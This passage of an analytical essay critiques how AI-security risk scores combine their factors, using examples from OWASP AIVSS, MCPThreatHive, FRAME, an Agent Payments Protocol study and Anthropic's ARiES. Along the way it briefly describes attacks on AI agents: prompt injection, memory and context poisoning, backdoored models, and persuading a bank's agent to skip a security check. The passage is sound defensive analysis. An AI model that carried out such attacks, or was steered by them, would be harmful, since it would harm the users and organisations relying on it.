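| Sum plus pairwise terms | Weighted sum + w₅PS + w₆PA + w₇PR + w₈SA + w₉SR + w₁₀AR | 10 |
| Full multilinear form | Sum plus pairwise terms + w₁₁PSA + w₁₂PSR + w₁₃PAR + w₁₄SAR + w₁₅PSAR | 15 |

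In Keeney and Raiffa's theory, each letter stands for a value between 0 and 1 that the decision-maker has worked out for each level. A team that uses raw ratings instead also assumes that the levels are equally spaced.

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, because log(P × S × A × R) = log P + log S + log A + log R. A given step in one rating therefore multiplies the score by the same amount whatever the other ratings are. In the payments example, stealth multiplies the losses by 30 with or without the clerk. Multiplication works there because payments per day and days are on ratio scales, whereas a stealth rating is not.

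The multilinear form also explains why the product ranked the invented threats differently when the labels started at 0, 1 or 3. Adding a constant c to every rating and multiplying out gives:

(P + c)(S + c)(A + c)(R + c) = c⁴ + c³ × (sum of the ratings) + c² × (sum of the six pairs) + c × (sum of the four triples) + PSAR

If c is 0, only the four-way product is left, and a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. If c is 1, all the terms have equal coefficients. If c is 3, each single rating has a coefficient of 27, while the four-way product still has a coefficient of 1. As c grows, the ranking approaches that of the plain sum. A team that starts its labels at 1 instead of 0 has changed the strength of every interaction, probably without discussing it.

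*Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) offers a compromise between the weighted sum and the full form. Under certain conditions, one constant, k, sets the strength of all the interactions. Each pair's coefficient is k times the product of its two factors' coefficients, each triple's is k² times the product of its three, and a k of 0 gives a weighted sum. There are as many conditions to check as factors, and each involves only a trade-off between two factors or a gamble on one. But a single k gives all six pairwise interactions the same sign, so the score can't represent stealth making autonomy worse while making remediation resistance less important.

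### Choosing the pair chooses the winner

The simplest way to add an interaction is to pick one pair and add its product to the plain sum. Two choices give these results for the invented threats:

| Threat | Plain sum | Sum + autonomy × stealth | Sum + persistence × stealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory entry | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| One-off injection | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Backdoored model | 9 | 9 | 18 |
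| Self-directed intrusion agent | 8 | 12 | 12 |

The intrusion agent ranks first with each of the three pairs that include autonomy, such as autonomy × stealth, and the backdoored model ranks first with the other three, such as persistence × stealth.

Both choices in the table are easy to defend. An interaction between autonomy and stealth makes sense because an unsupervised agent does more damage than a supervised one each day it goes unnoticed. Persistence also interacts with stealth, since a foothold that could last a year matters much less if someone finds it in the first week. An assessor who already suspects that the intrusion agent is the greatest threat can therefore justify whichever formula ranks it first.

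Even a weak interaction can change the ranking. If the team adds autonomy × stealth, multiplied by a coefficient, to the score, the intrusion agent ranks above the backdoored model once the coefficient exceeds 0.25. At that value, each additional level of autonomy increases the effect of a one-level rise in stealth by a quarter of a point.

The effect of the interaction coefficient also depends on how the levels are numbered. If the team relabels its levels from 0–3 to 1–4, the product of autonomy and stealth becomes (A + 1)(S + 1) = AS + A + S + 1, so an interaction coefficient of 1 also doubles the scoring weights of autonomy and stealth. The totals become 18 for the poisoned memory entry, 17 for the one-off injection, 17 for the backdoored model and 21 for the intrusion agent. The one-off injection, previously last, now ties with the backdoored model. In a plain sum, this kind of relabelling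 never changes the ranking.

To keep the original ranking under the new labels, the team would have to set the separate weights for autonomy and stealth to 0. Someone who saw only those weights would conclude that neither factor mattered on its own. Readers therefore can't interpret an interaction coefficient until the team states where each scale starts.

Thinking through how the damage happens may lead to a formula that isn't in the table of four. A threat stays active until it ends by itself or until someone finds and removes it, whichever comes first. The number of harmful actions is then roughly:

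actions per day × the smaller of (lifetime if left alone) and (days to detect + days to remove)

Suppose an agent makes 50 fraudulent payments a day and would continue for 90 days, but the company takes ten days to notice it and two more to shut it out. The total is 50 × 12 = 600 payments. Doubling the agent's lifetime to 180 days would not change that total, but cutting it to five days would reduce it to 250. The calculation adds detection time (stealth) to removal time (remediation resistance), caps the sum at the agent's lifetime (persistence), and multiplies the result by the number of payments per day (autonomy). Adding a single interaction term between two factors to a score would not reproduce this, and the calculation requires days and counts instead of ratings.

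### What the extra terms cost

The number of coefficients grows quickly:

| Factors | Weighted sum | Sum plus pairwise terms | Full multilinear form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |

A score that combines four factors and includes every interaction among them has 15 coefficients. A score that combines ten factors and includes only pairwise interactions has 55, ten for the individual factors and 45 for the pairs. If Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per factor applies to every coefficient, fitting the four-factor score would require 225 to 300 threats with known outcomes, and fitting the ten-factor score would require 825 to 1,100.

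Experts can supply the coefficients instead, but small errors in their judgements add up. For the full four-factor form, a manager could consider the 16 threats that have every factor at either 0 or 3. The mildest gets 0 points, the worst gets 100, and the manager scores the other 14. Suppose a threat that is high only on autonomy gets 20, one that is high only on stealth gets 15, and one that is high on both gets 50. The interaction is 50 − 20 − 15 = 15 points. If each of these three scores could be off by 5 points, the true interaction could be anywhere from 0 to 30. The four-way coefficient depends on all 14 scores, so it could be off by as much as 70 points.

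Keeney (1976) considers independence conditions important, "if not essential", because people find it hard to weigh several attributes at once. In the fire department example, these conditions allow the five arrival times to be grouped into engines and ladder trucks before the two groups are combined, which reduces the number of coefficients from 31 in the full form to 12. Each question is also about something a fire officer knows, such as how soon the second ladder truck must arrive, instead of at eight minutes, to make up for the first taking four minutes instead of three. In the example, the answer is 5.7 minutes after the call.

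Interactions also magnify rating errors. In the plain sum, a one-level mistake changes the total by one point. With autonomy × stealth added, a one-level mistake in stealth changes the total by one point plus the autonomy rating. If an assessor rates the stealth of the one-off injection as 2 instead of 1, its total rises from 8 to 12, which moves it from last place to a tie for first. In the plain sum, its total would rise from 5 to 6 and it would still be last.

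An interaction also makes the score harder to audit. With a plain sum, a reviewer can attribute two of the intrusion agent's eight points to stealth and two to autonomy. With the interaction, four of its 12 points belong to the two factors jointly. Better monitoring that lowered stealth to 0 would remove six points, and so would an approval step that lowered autonomy to 0. Doing both would remove eight points, but a manager who added up the two benefits would expect 12. The smaller total can be correct, because better monitoring prevents less damage if the approval step already stops most of it.

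### Products of correlated factors

Homeland security has long used the standard formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) defines vulnerability as the conditional probability that protective systems fail to contain a particular event, as the levees of New Orleans failed during Hurricane Katrina. Under that definition, the product is the expected loss, which is the chance of an attack times the chance that it succeeds times the resulting loss. None of the four factors in a containment score is a conditional probability, so this justification for multiplying doesn't apply to them.

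The formula can give wrong results even when its inputs are real probabilities. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that it ignores correlations among its components, that the resulting risks can't be added together, and that the scores can't show how best to divide a defence budget. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, argue that the missing correlations can reverse the formula's rankings. Their article is a combative reply to a critic, but the mathematical point is right, as an invented example can confirm.

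Suppose half the attacks on a company's first AI assistant are crude, succeed 90% of the time and cost the company $10,000 when they succeed. The other half are elaborate, succeed 10% of the time and cost $90,000. Both kinds have an expected loss of $9,000 per attack, but multiplying the average success rate (50%) by the average cost ($50,000) gives $25,000. Attacks on the company's second assistant all succeed 40% of the time and cost $40,000, for an expected loss of $16,000. Multiplying the averages therefore ranks the first assistant as the greater risk, although its expected loss per attack is lower.

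Multiplying ratings can overstate the danger when a team gives one set of average ratings to a whole class of threats, such as memory poisoning. This happens if some of the attacks are very persistent and others very stealthy, but few are both. Adding the averages avoids this error, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages however the factors are correlated.

Two factors interact when the harm from one depends on the level of the other, whether or not their ratings are correlated. Persistence and stealth, for example, could be uncorrelated across a list of threats and still do far more damage together than separately. If correlated factors also have an interaction term, the score counts their common cause again. In the earlier example, better record-keeping lowered the poisoned memory entry's ratings for stealth and remediation resistance by one level each. This lowers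 the plain sum by two points, from 8 to 6, but if the score also includes persistence × stealth, it falls by five points, from 14 to 9.

Brown and Cox also object to assigning fixed probabilities to an intelligent attacker's actions, since attackers may know things that analysts don't and may even use a published estimate to decide where to strike. Cox recommends predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choosing a defence with that in mind. This method accounts for the fact that strengthening one system may send attackers to another, an interaction that no formula for a single threat can include.

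### A weighted sum with multipliers

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCPThreatHive*, combine a sum with a few interactions. Their open-source platform collects reports of threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI agents use outside tools, and scores each threat from 0 to 10. The default base score is a weighted sum of four factors:

| Factor | Scoring weight | Values |
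|---|---|---|
| Severity of the security impact | 0.35 | Level on a seven-level scale, divided by 7 |
| Attack success rate | 0.30 | 0 to 1 |
| Persistence or scope | 0.20 | Transient 0.5, session 0.75, long-term 1.0 |
| Ease of exploitation | 0.15 | Insider-only 0.33, moderate 0.66, trivial 1.0 |

The platform then applies priority multipliers: 1.20 for attacks on the meaning of text or on the model's inference, 1.15 for attacks that chain several tools, and 1.10 for attacks that are hard to observe while they run. These multipliers create interactions because they increase the effect of every factor in the sum. For example, moving from transient to long-term persistence adds 1 point to the score of an attack that is easy to observe and 1.1 points to the score of one that is hard to observe. This interaction is much weaker than the one in the payments example.

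Shen and colleagues don't specify whether the multipliers stack when an attack meets more than one description. Their formula has a single multiplier, P, and their worked example uses only one. The answer matters because the platform caps scores at 10:

| Multiplier | Base score at which the threat becomes Critical (9.0) | Base score at which the cap applies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.00 | 10.00 |
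| 1.20 alone | 7.50 | 8.33 |
| All three, stacked (1.518) | 5.93 | 6.59 |

If the interaction adjustments stack, a threat in the middle of the Medium band could become Critical, and every threat with all three properties and a base score above 6.59 would score exactly 10.

The cap affects the worked example, a direct prompt injection whose effect lasts for one session. Its base score is 8.55 (High), and multiplying by 1.20 gives 10.26, which the platform reduces to 10.0 (Critical). If the effect were long-term, the base score would be 9.05 but the final score would still be 10.0, so the cap hides a difference in persistence for the threats that a team most needs to tell apart.

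Shen and colleagues say that the Critical rating for direct prompt injection is consistent with evidence that it is the best-established threat of its kind. This supports the band for one threat, but a multiplier of 1.10 would also have produced a Critical rating (9.4). Organisations can change the scoring weights or replace the formula, but any that keep the multipliers should at least decide whether to stack them.

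### A product in which one zero is decisive

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) uses multiplication to assess attacks on machine learning systems. The system's owner answers questions about a particular attacker, such as whether the attacker can alter the training data. The framework converts each answer to a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the numbers relevant to an attack. It then rescales the product and multiplies it by the attack's impact and by the attack's success rate in published research.

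A single zero makes the whole score zero. That makes sense here, because an attacker who can't touch the training data can't poison it. The same rule would suit the four containment factors poorly, as the backdoored model's product of zero showed. Of the 256 possible combinations of ratings from 0 to 3, 175 contain at least one 0, so multiplying the ratings would give more than two thirds of all combinations the same score.

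Multiplication also doesn't give every impossible attack a score of zero. For example, an attack that needs the model's confidence scores can't work on a system that reveals only its final decisions. But the answer "decision outputs" gets a number above 0, so it doesn't bring the product to zero. Shapira and colleagues therefore list special cases in which the framework sets the score to zero by rule.

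The rescaling introduces a different kind of interaction, because each attack's score depends on the other attacks on the list. The framework adds a tiny constant to each product to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, takes the logarithm, and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0, even if the attacker could carry it out. Suppose the products range from 0.01 to 1 and the constant is one millionth. The attack at 0.01 gets 0. Adding an impossible attack with a product of 0 to the list would raise the score of the attack at 0.01 to about 0.67.

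The published impact formula also seems to contain an error. According to the text, impact rises with the number and severity of consequences, but the formula multiplies together (1 − severity) for each consequence, so the most harmful attacks get the lowest scores. For example, two consequences with severities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Subtracting this product from 1 gives 0.98, which matches the description and the way the framework combines digital and physical attacks.

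### When a sum is close enough

*Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (Keeney, 1971) treats the additive form as a special case and discusses simple forms as approximations when their assumptions fail. A plain sum can be a good approximation for sorting a long, varied list. Across all 256 combinations of ratings, it correlates at 0.88 with the sum plus autonomy × stealth. The two versions with different pairs in the earlier table correlate at only 0.78 with each other. A team that knows some interaction exists, but not which one, may therefore do better with the plain sum than with a guess. The plain sum correlates at only 0.68 with the product of all four ratings.

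These figures weight every combination equally, unlike a real list of threats, and like Dawes's results they are little guide to the order at the top of a list. A team can check its own list by recalculating the scores with the largest interaction that anyone on the team would defend. With autonomy × stealth, the one-off injection stays in last place until the coefficient exceeds 1.33, so the plain sum is good enough for deciding that the injection can wait. But the backdoored model and the intrusion agent change places at 0.25, so choosing between them takes more than the plain sum.

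A sum misleads most when an attack is impossible without one of the factors, because high ratings on the others can still make the attack look urgent. A sum can also lead a company to choose the wrong fix. In the payments example, suppose the company can afford either a clerk or a monitoring system that detects a stealthy attack in one day instead of 30. If autonomy and stealth have equal weights and each measure lowers its factor by three levels, both measures lower the sum equally. Starting from 1,500 fraudulent payments, the clerk would reduce the total to 60 and the monitoring system to 50, so treating them as equally useful is nearly right. But once the company has hired the clerk, adding the monitoring system prevents only another 58 fraudulent payments, even though it lowers the sum by as much as before.

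## How does OWASP's scoring system for AI agents combine its factors?

In AIVSS, an assessor adds ten ratings of an AI agent and uses the total to raise the CVSS score of a flaw in that agent. The same total raises a low CVSS score more than a high one.

Version 0.8 appears to be the latest. Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) dates its release to 19 March 2026. TrustThink's catalogue entry, *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025), dates version 0.5 to 30 July 2025. A November blog notice, *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), gave 2026 as the expected release year for version 1.0.

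### The procedure

An assessor using version 0.8 takes six steps:

1. Score the flaw with CVSS version 4.0. Scores from version 3.1 aren't allowed.
2. Rate ten properties of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1, and add the ratings to get the factor sum. The properties are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, awareness of context, non-determinism (how much the agent's behaviour varies for the same input), opacity, persistence, dynamic identity (whether the agent can take on other roles or permissions), interaction with other agents, and self-modification.
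3. Choose a threat multiplier: 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The default is 0.97.
4. Calculate the uplift: (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier.
5. Add the uplift to the CVSS score and multiply the total by the mitigation factor, which is 1 for absent or weak controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The default is 1.
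6. Round to one decimal place and read off the severity band, using the same boundaries as CVSS.

In OWASP's goal manipulation example, slowly steering the assistant is difficult and only makes its answers inaccurate, so the CVSS score is 2.1 (Low). Language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification each get 1, autonomy gets 0.5, and the other three properties get 0, for a factor sum of 6.5.

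Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The flaw therefore moves from Low to High, and the agent's properties supply about 70% of the final score.

### Why a factor counts for more when CVSS is low

The uplift closes part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. At the default multiplier, each factor rated 1 closes 9.7% of that gap, so it adds more points when the CVSS score is lower. The table assumes a mitigation factor of 1.

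| CVSS score | Points added by one full factor | Score with a factor sum of 5 | Score with a factor sum of 10 | Factor sum needed for Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.77 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 9 |
| 5.3 | 0.46 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| 7.1 | 0.28 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 7 |
| 9.4 | 0.06 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 0 |

Multiplying out the formula, with S for the factor sum, gives:

CVSS + 0.97 × S − 0.097 × CVSS × S

The last part is an interaction term, and its sign is negative. The worse the flaw, the less the agent's properties matter.

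This doesn't fit OWASP's explanation of the formula, which is that an agent's capabilities act as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws. A multiplier adds most to the worst flaws, so doubling a score of 4 adds four points, while doubling a score of 2 adds two. OWASP's example is a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database and email the contents to a competitor. The formula does move this flaw from High to Critical if the agent's factor sum is at least 5. But a sum of 5 adds only one point to a flaw at 8.0, whereas it adds almost four to a flaw at 2.0.

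The design keeps every score at or below 10 without the cap that Shen and colleagues' multipliers need. It still shrinks the score differences among the worst threats, but it doesn't erase them before rounding.

The formula gives its strangest results for flaws with the lowest CVSS scores. CVSS assigns 0 to a flaw that causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The AIVSS procedure makes no exception for such a flaw, so it would score 6.3 in an agent with a factor sum of 6.5, whereas multiplying the CVSS score would leave it at 0.

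When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises teams to restrict the agent instead of focusing on the patch. They might reduce its autonomy, limit its tools or shorten its memory. In the goal manipulation example, the tools rating is already 0, but requiring approval for every action and limiting memory to one session would lower the factor sum to 5.5 and the score from 7.1 to 6.3. Most of the remaining points come from properties such as non-determinism and control through natural language, which are hard to remove from an assistant built on a language model.

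### Ten equal factors

The ten factors have equal weights and don't interact. Full autonomy adds the same number of points whether or not anyone can trace what the agent does, so AIVSS can't represent an interaction like the one between autonomy and stealth in the payments example.

OWASP publishes a table of the factors that most influence each type of risk, but the formula doesn't use it. For the risk of untraceable agents, the table lists opacity, dynamic identity and non-determinism. In the worked example for this risk, where a software defect leaves gaps in the agents' logs, these three factors contribute 2.5 to the factor sum and the other seven contribute 4.

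If the company left the faulty logs in place but added a second, complete record of every action, opacity would fall from 1 to 0 and the score would fall from 8.3 to 7.8. The agents would still be rated High for untraceability, even though their every action could be traced. Cutting them off from all other agents would lower the score by the same amount as adding the record.

The table is also inconsistent with one of the worked examples. It lists all ten factors as relevant to supply chain attacks and highlights autonomy, tools and self-modification, but the worked example for these attacks rates self-modification 0.

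When threats have the same CVSS score, threat multiplier and mitigation factor, AIVSS ranks them in the same order as a plain sum, so the objections to adding ordinal ratings apply here too. The four invented threats illustrate this, with their sums out of 12 used in place of the ten factors. If each threat exploits a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, the backdoored model scores 8.6, the poisoned memory entry and the intrusion agent tie at 8.2, and the one-off injection scores 7.0. Different CVSS scores can change the order. Raising the CVSS score of the one-off injection's flaw to 7.8 would move that threat into first place, at 8.7.

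Whether the factors can change a ranking also depends on whether assessors rate the agent once or separately for each flaw. The rubric is worded in terms of the agent, so assessors may rate it once and reuse the factor sum for all of its flaws, which keeps the flaws in CVSS order. With a factor sum of 7.5, for example, CVSS scores of 3, 5, 7 and 9 become 8.1, 8.6, 9.2 and 9.7. The worked examples rate each flaw separately, giving some properties 0 because they play no part in the attack.

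### Ten examples in two bands

The ten worked examples all use the default multiplier and assume no effective mitigation:

| Risk | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS | AIVSS band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | Critical |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Supply chain attack | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | Critical |
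| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | High |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | High |

The examples' CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, while their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0. Three examples are rated Critical under CVSS and seven under AIVSS. The AIVSS range is narrower because the formula shrinks differences in CVSS scores. A one-point difference in CVSS becomes 0.37 points in AIVSS when the factor sum is 6.5, and 0.08 points when it is 9.5.

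OWASP says the uplift can "significantly reshuffle the rank order" that CVSS gives. That is possible when factor sums differ widely, but in these examples only one of the 45 pairs of risks changes order, with cascading failures overtaking identity impersonation. The two would return to their CVSS order if "partial", the middle rating, counted as 0.4 instead of 0.5.

According to the document, AIVSS scores are ordinal, so teams should not average them across findings and should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. A difference between 6.8 and 7.2 does matter because it crosses a band boundary.

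This advice is sensible for using the scores, but the same reasoning applies to calculating them, since the formula adds ten ordinal ratings and multiplies the result by a CVSS gap. Following the advice also makes the compression a bigger problem, because a team that looks only at bands can separate 36 of the 45 pairs using CVSS but only 21 using AIVSS. OWASP is also working on a decision tree to accompany the bands.

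### The constants

The choice of mitigation factor affects the band more than anything else in the formula. These are the results for the same ten examples:

| Score | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| AIVSS, absent or weak mitigation | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AIVSS, partial mitigation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| AIVSS, strong mitigation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

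Strong mitigation limits every score to 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is Medium, even if attackers are exploiting the flaw and could take over the whole system. Partial mitigation limits scores to 8.3, which is too low for a Critical rating. Strong mitigation lowers the score for tool misuse from 9.9 to 6.6, well below its CVSS score of 9.4, even though the document calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor".

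OWASP sets the factor no lower than 0.67 on the grounds that no control can fully remove the risk from agents that behave unpredictably. This supports some value above 0, but not 0.67 in particular. OWASP acknowledges that the value is provisional, that the designers chose it by consensus, and that data from real deployments should eventually correct it. A small correction could matter, because a factor of 0.71 would keep tool misuse in the High band.

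The reason also applies only to the risk the agent adds, but the factor reduces the whole score, including the part that comes from an ordinary technical flaw. This doesn't change the ranking of flaws within the same agent, but it can make a severe flaw in a well-defended agent look less urgent than a mild one in another agent. Tool misuse with strong mitigation scores lower than goal manipulation with no mitigation.

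The document suggests that companies use AIVSS scores, along with qualitative judgement, to decide how much review an agent needs before release. A team in a hurry therefore has a reason to describe its controls as strong. The default of 1 offers some protection, since the assessor must show that the controls work before using a lower number.

OWASP sets the threat multiplier to 0.97 by default, close to the maximum of 1, because it considers a published exploit for an agent almost as dangerous as an active attack. It argues that many such exploits are plain text and that attackers can use AI systems to turn a description into a working attack. This reasoning doesn't explain why the multiplier falls to 0.50 when there is no known exploit. If exploits are so easy to produce, not having seen one yet should be only slightly reassuring.

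The lower multiplier of 0.50 has a large effect on flaws with low CVSS scores. Goal manipulation falls from 7.1 to 4.7, while tool misuse falls only from 9.9 to 9.7.

### The contributor survey

In December 2025, OWASP asked expert contributors to rank the ten risks by severity. The published account groups them roughly as follows:

| Position in the survey | Risks, with AIVSS scores |
|---|---|
| Highest | Access control violation (9.7) |
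| Close behind | Critical systems interaction (9.2), goal manipulation (7.1) |
| Upper middle | Orchestration exploitation (10.0), tool misuse (9.9), memory manipulation (8.9) |
| Middle | Supply chain attack (9.7), identity impersonation (9.3) |
| Lower | Untraceability (8.3), cascading failures (9.4) |

Goal manipulation ranks near the top of the survey but has the lowest score. If risks in the same row count as tied, the rank correlation between the survey and the scores is 0.03, so the two rankings are practically unrelated. Leaving out goal manipulation raises the correlation to 0.30.

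The contributors ranked whole categories of risk, whereas each score describes one scenario, so the difference doesn't show that the formula is wrong. They ranked goal manipulation high because it can do irreversible harm when an agent controls financial systems or production infrastructure. In the scored scenario, an assistant without relevant tools gives inaccurate answers.

Elsewhere, the same document describes a goal manipulation attack in which a caller pretends to be desperate and persuades a bank's agent to skip a 24-hour security check, gaining control of someone's account. If that flaw had a CVSS score of 8.7 and the same factor sum of 6.5, it would score 9.5. The choice of scenario could therefore account for the whole disagreement. For the same reason, the ten published scores are a poor basis for ranking the ten categories.

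The survey is harder to reconcile with the document's own list of risks, which OWASP presents in "descending order of expert-assessed severity". Goal manipulation is tenth.

It also offers less support for the formula than OWASP claims. OWASP concludes that perceived severity depends mainly on autonomy, authorisation and connections to real-world systems. If so, those properties should probably have more weight than the rest, but the formula weights all ten equally.

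The average positions of the ten risks covered only 31% of the possible range, and the document cites this narrow spread as support for a "weighted, multi-factor scoring approach". But averages also bunch together when people disagree, because a risk that half the contributors put first and half put last ends up in the middle. The people surveyed were also contributors to the project, so their views are hardly the "external validation signal" that the document describes.

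### What changed from version 0.5

In version 0.5, OWASP averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum:

AIVSS = ((CVSS + factor sum) / 2) × threat multiplier

The stated reason for averaging the CVSS score and the factor sum was that the technical flaw and the agent around it are equally important. At the default multiplier of 0.97, a full factor or a full point of CVSS always added 0.485 points. Goal manipulation had a CVSS score of 2.1 and a factor sum of 4.0, so its final score was (2.1 + 4.0) / 2 × 0.97 = 2.96, or 3.0 after rounding.

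An average can also lower a score, which the new formula never does before mitigation. The supply chain attack completely took over the host computer and had a CVSS score of 9.3, but its factor sum was 1.0, so its AIVSS score was 5.0, or Medium. OWASP defended this result by arguing that the agent was merely the victim of an ordinary software flaw and that its capabilities didn't make the initial attack much worse.

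In version 0.8, the supply chain attack scores 9.7. Nearly all of the increase comes from the new formula, which would give 9.4 even with the old factor sum. Goal manipulation rises from 3.0 to 7.1. The new formula alone would raise it to 5.2, and higher ratings account for the rest. The factor sums went up in all ten examples, although most of the scenarios barely changed.

The old factor sums are unreliable. In seven of the ten examples, the printed total is higher than the sum of the printed ratings:

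| Risk | Printed factor sum | Actual sum of the ratings | Printed score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 8.5 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Access control violation | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 6.5 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Cascading failures | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Identity impersonation | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Memory manipulation | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
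| Untraceability | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Correcting the totals moves orchestration exploitation and cascading failures from High to Medium, leaving two High risks instead of four. Version 0.5 states that the factor sums were "adjusted to align with the specified risk ranking", which may explain the errors. Because the ranking came first, the scores can't count as evidence for it. In version 0.8, all ten totals are correct.

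Three smaller changes also affect comparisons between the versions. In the current list of factors, control through natural language replaces goal-driven planning. The threat multiplier used to apply to the whole score and now applies only to the uplift. Its value for a flaw with no known exploit was tentatively 0.91 in version 0.5 and is now 0.50.

### Scoring threats to the Agent Payments Protocol

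*Beyond the Mandate*, the security analysis of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, shows how much the change of formula can matter. It uses the averaging formula, with no reduction for mitigation, to score each of its 48 threats separately for every system design the threat applies to.

Eight of the 48 threats reached the High band in at least one design, and the researchers built demonstration attacks for those eight. One was context poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading text that a shopping agent reads before the user signs a payment authorisation. Replay, in which someone reuses a signed authorisation, fell just short, scoring 6.3 in a system with one shopping agent and 6.7 in one where several agents could reuse the authorisation at the same time.

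Putting the same CVSS scores and factor sums into the version 0.8 formula gives different results:

| Threat | CVSS | Factor sum | Version 0.5 formula | Version 0.8 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context poisoning | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Replay, one agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Replay, several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 (Medium) | 9.4 (Critical) |

A proper assessment under version 0.8 would replace the rating for goal-driven planning with one for natural-language control, but all three results would be Critical whatever that rating was. With a CVSS score of 8.9, a single factor rated 0.5 makes a threat Critical. Under the old formula, replay was left out of the demonstrations because of its low factor sum, but under the new one it would have been Critical almost regardless of the agent's properties.

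*Beyond the Mandate* also tests whether other people would reach the same severity bands as the single rater who assigned the original scores. Eight independent participants from universities and industry each rated 15 of 25 threats on the eleven CVSS metrics and ten agent factors. Of the 120 scores calculated from their ratings, 111 (92.5%) fell in the same band as the original.

Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98, so 25 threats weren't enough to measure agreement precisely. The result applies only to the bands, and assessors can disagree about several factors but still arrive at the same band. Such disagreement would be even less likely to change the band under version 0.8 for threats such as replay, because any two assessors who agreed on a CVSS score of 8.9 and rated at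 least one factor above 0 would both get Critical.

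## Why does one AI developer add its factors and another multiply them?

Anthropic and NVIDIA have each published a formula for scoring AI risks. Anthropic scores people who misuse its models and adds three components. NVIDIA scores the hazards of its own products, adding some factors in pairs and multiplying the results.

### What ARiES adds up

Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) runs from 0 to 100. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) applied it to 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

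| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Clarity of intent, technical sophistication, intelligence about the actor, attempts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and the interface the actor used |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's part in the operation |

"Vulnerability" here means the model's contribution to the harm, while in CVSS it means a software flaw. Programmatic access and coding agents such as Claude Code get the most points for interface because they can automate actions. Claude grades technical sophistication from the actor's prompts and tool use, while safety classifiers and human investigators rate impact. The total puts each account in a Low, Medium, High or Critical tier. Guru and colleagues don't explain why they chose 35, 35 and 30 points, or how they split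 Threat's 35 points among its four parts.

The interface rating relates to autonomy, and the rating for evading detection relates to stealth. Nothing corresponds to persistence or remediation resistance. Leaving them out is reasonable for a company that can end the misuse by closing an account and doesn't have to clean up the victim's network.

### The argument for addition

Guru and colleagues give two scenarios in which the traditional formula, threat × vulnerability × impact, would wrongly put the risk at zero. In the first, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. The product is zero because the user has no clear intent to attack anyone, even though the exploit exists. In the second, someone with openly malicious aims uses Claude to build working malware. The product is again zero because nobody has found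 a victim, although Anthropic could still prevent the attack at this stage.

With Anthropic's own components, neither case would necessarily reach zero. Intent is only one of the four parts of Threat, and Impact includes potential consequences. Starting each scale at 1 would also get rid of the zeros. The better reason to avoid a product is that it gives low scores to lopsided cases even when no component is zero, as these invented accounts show:

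| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product, rescaled to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental exploit | 5 | 30 | 25 | 60 | 10 |
| Malware without a known victim | 30 | 25 | 5 | 60 | 10 |
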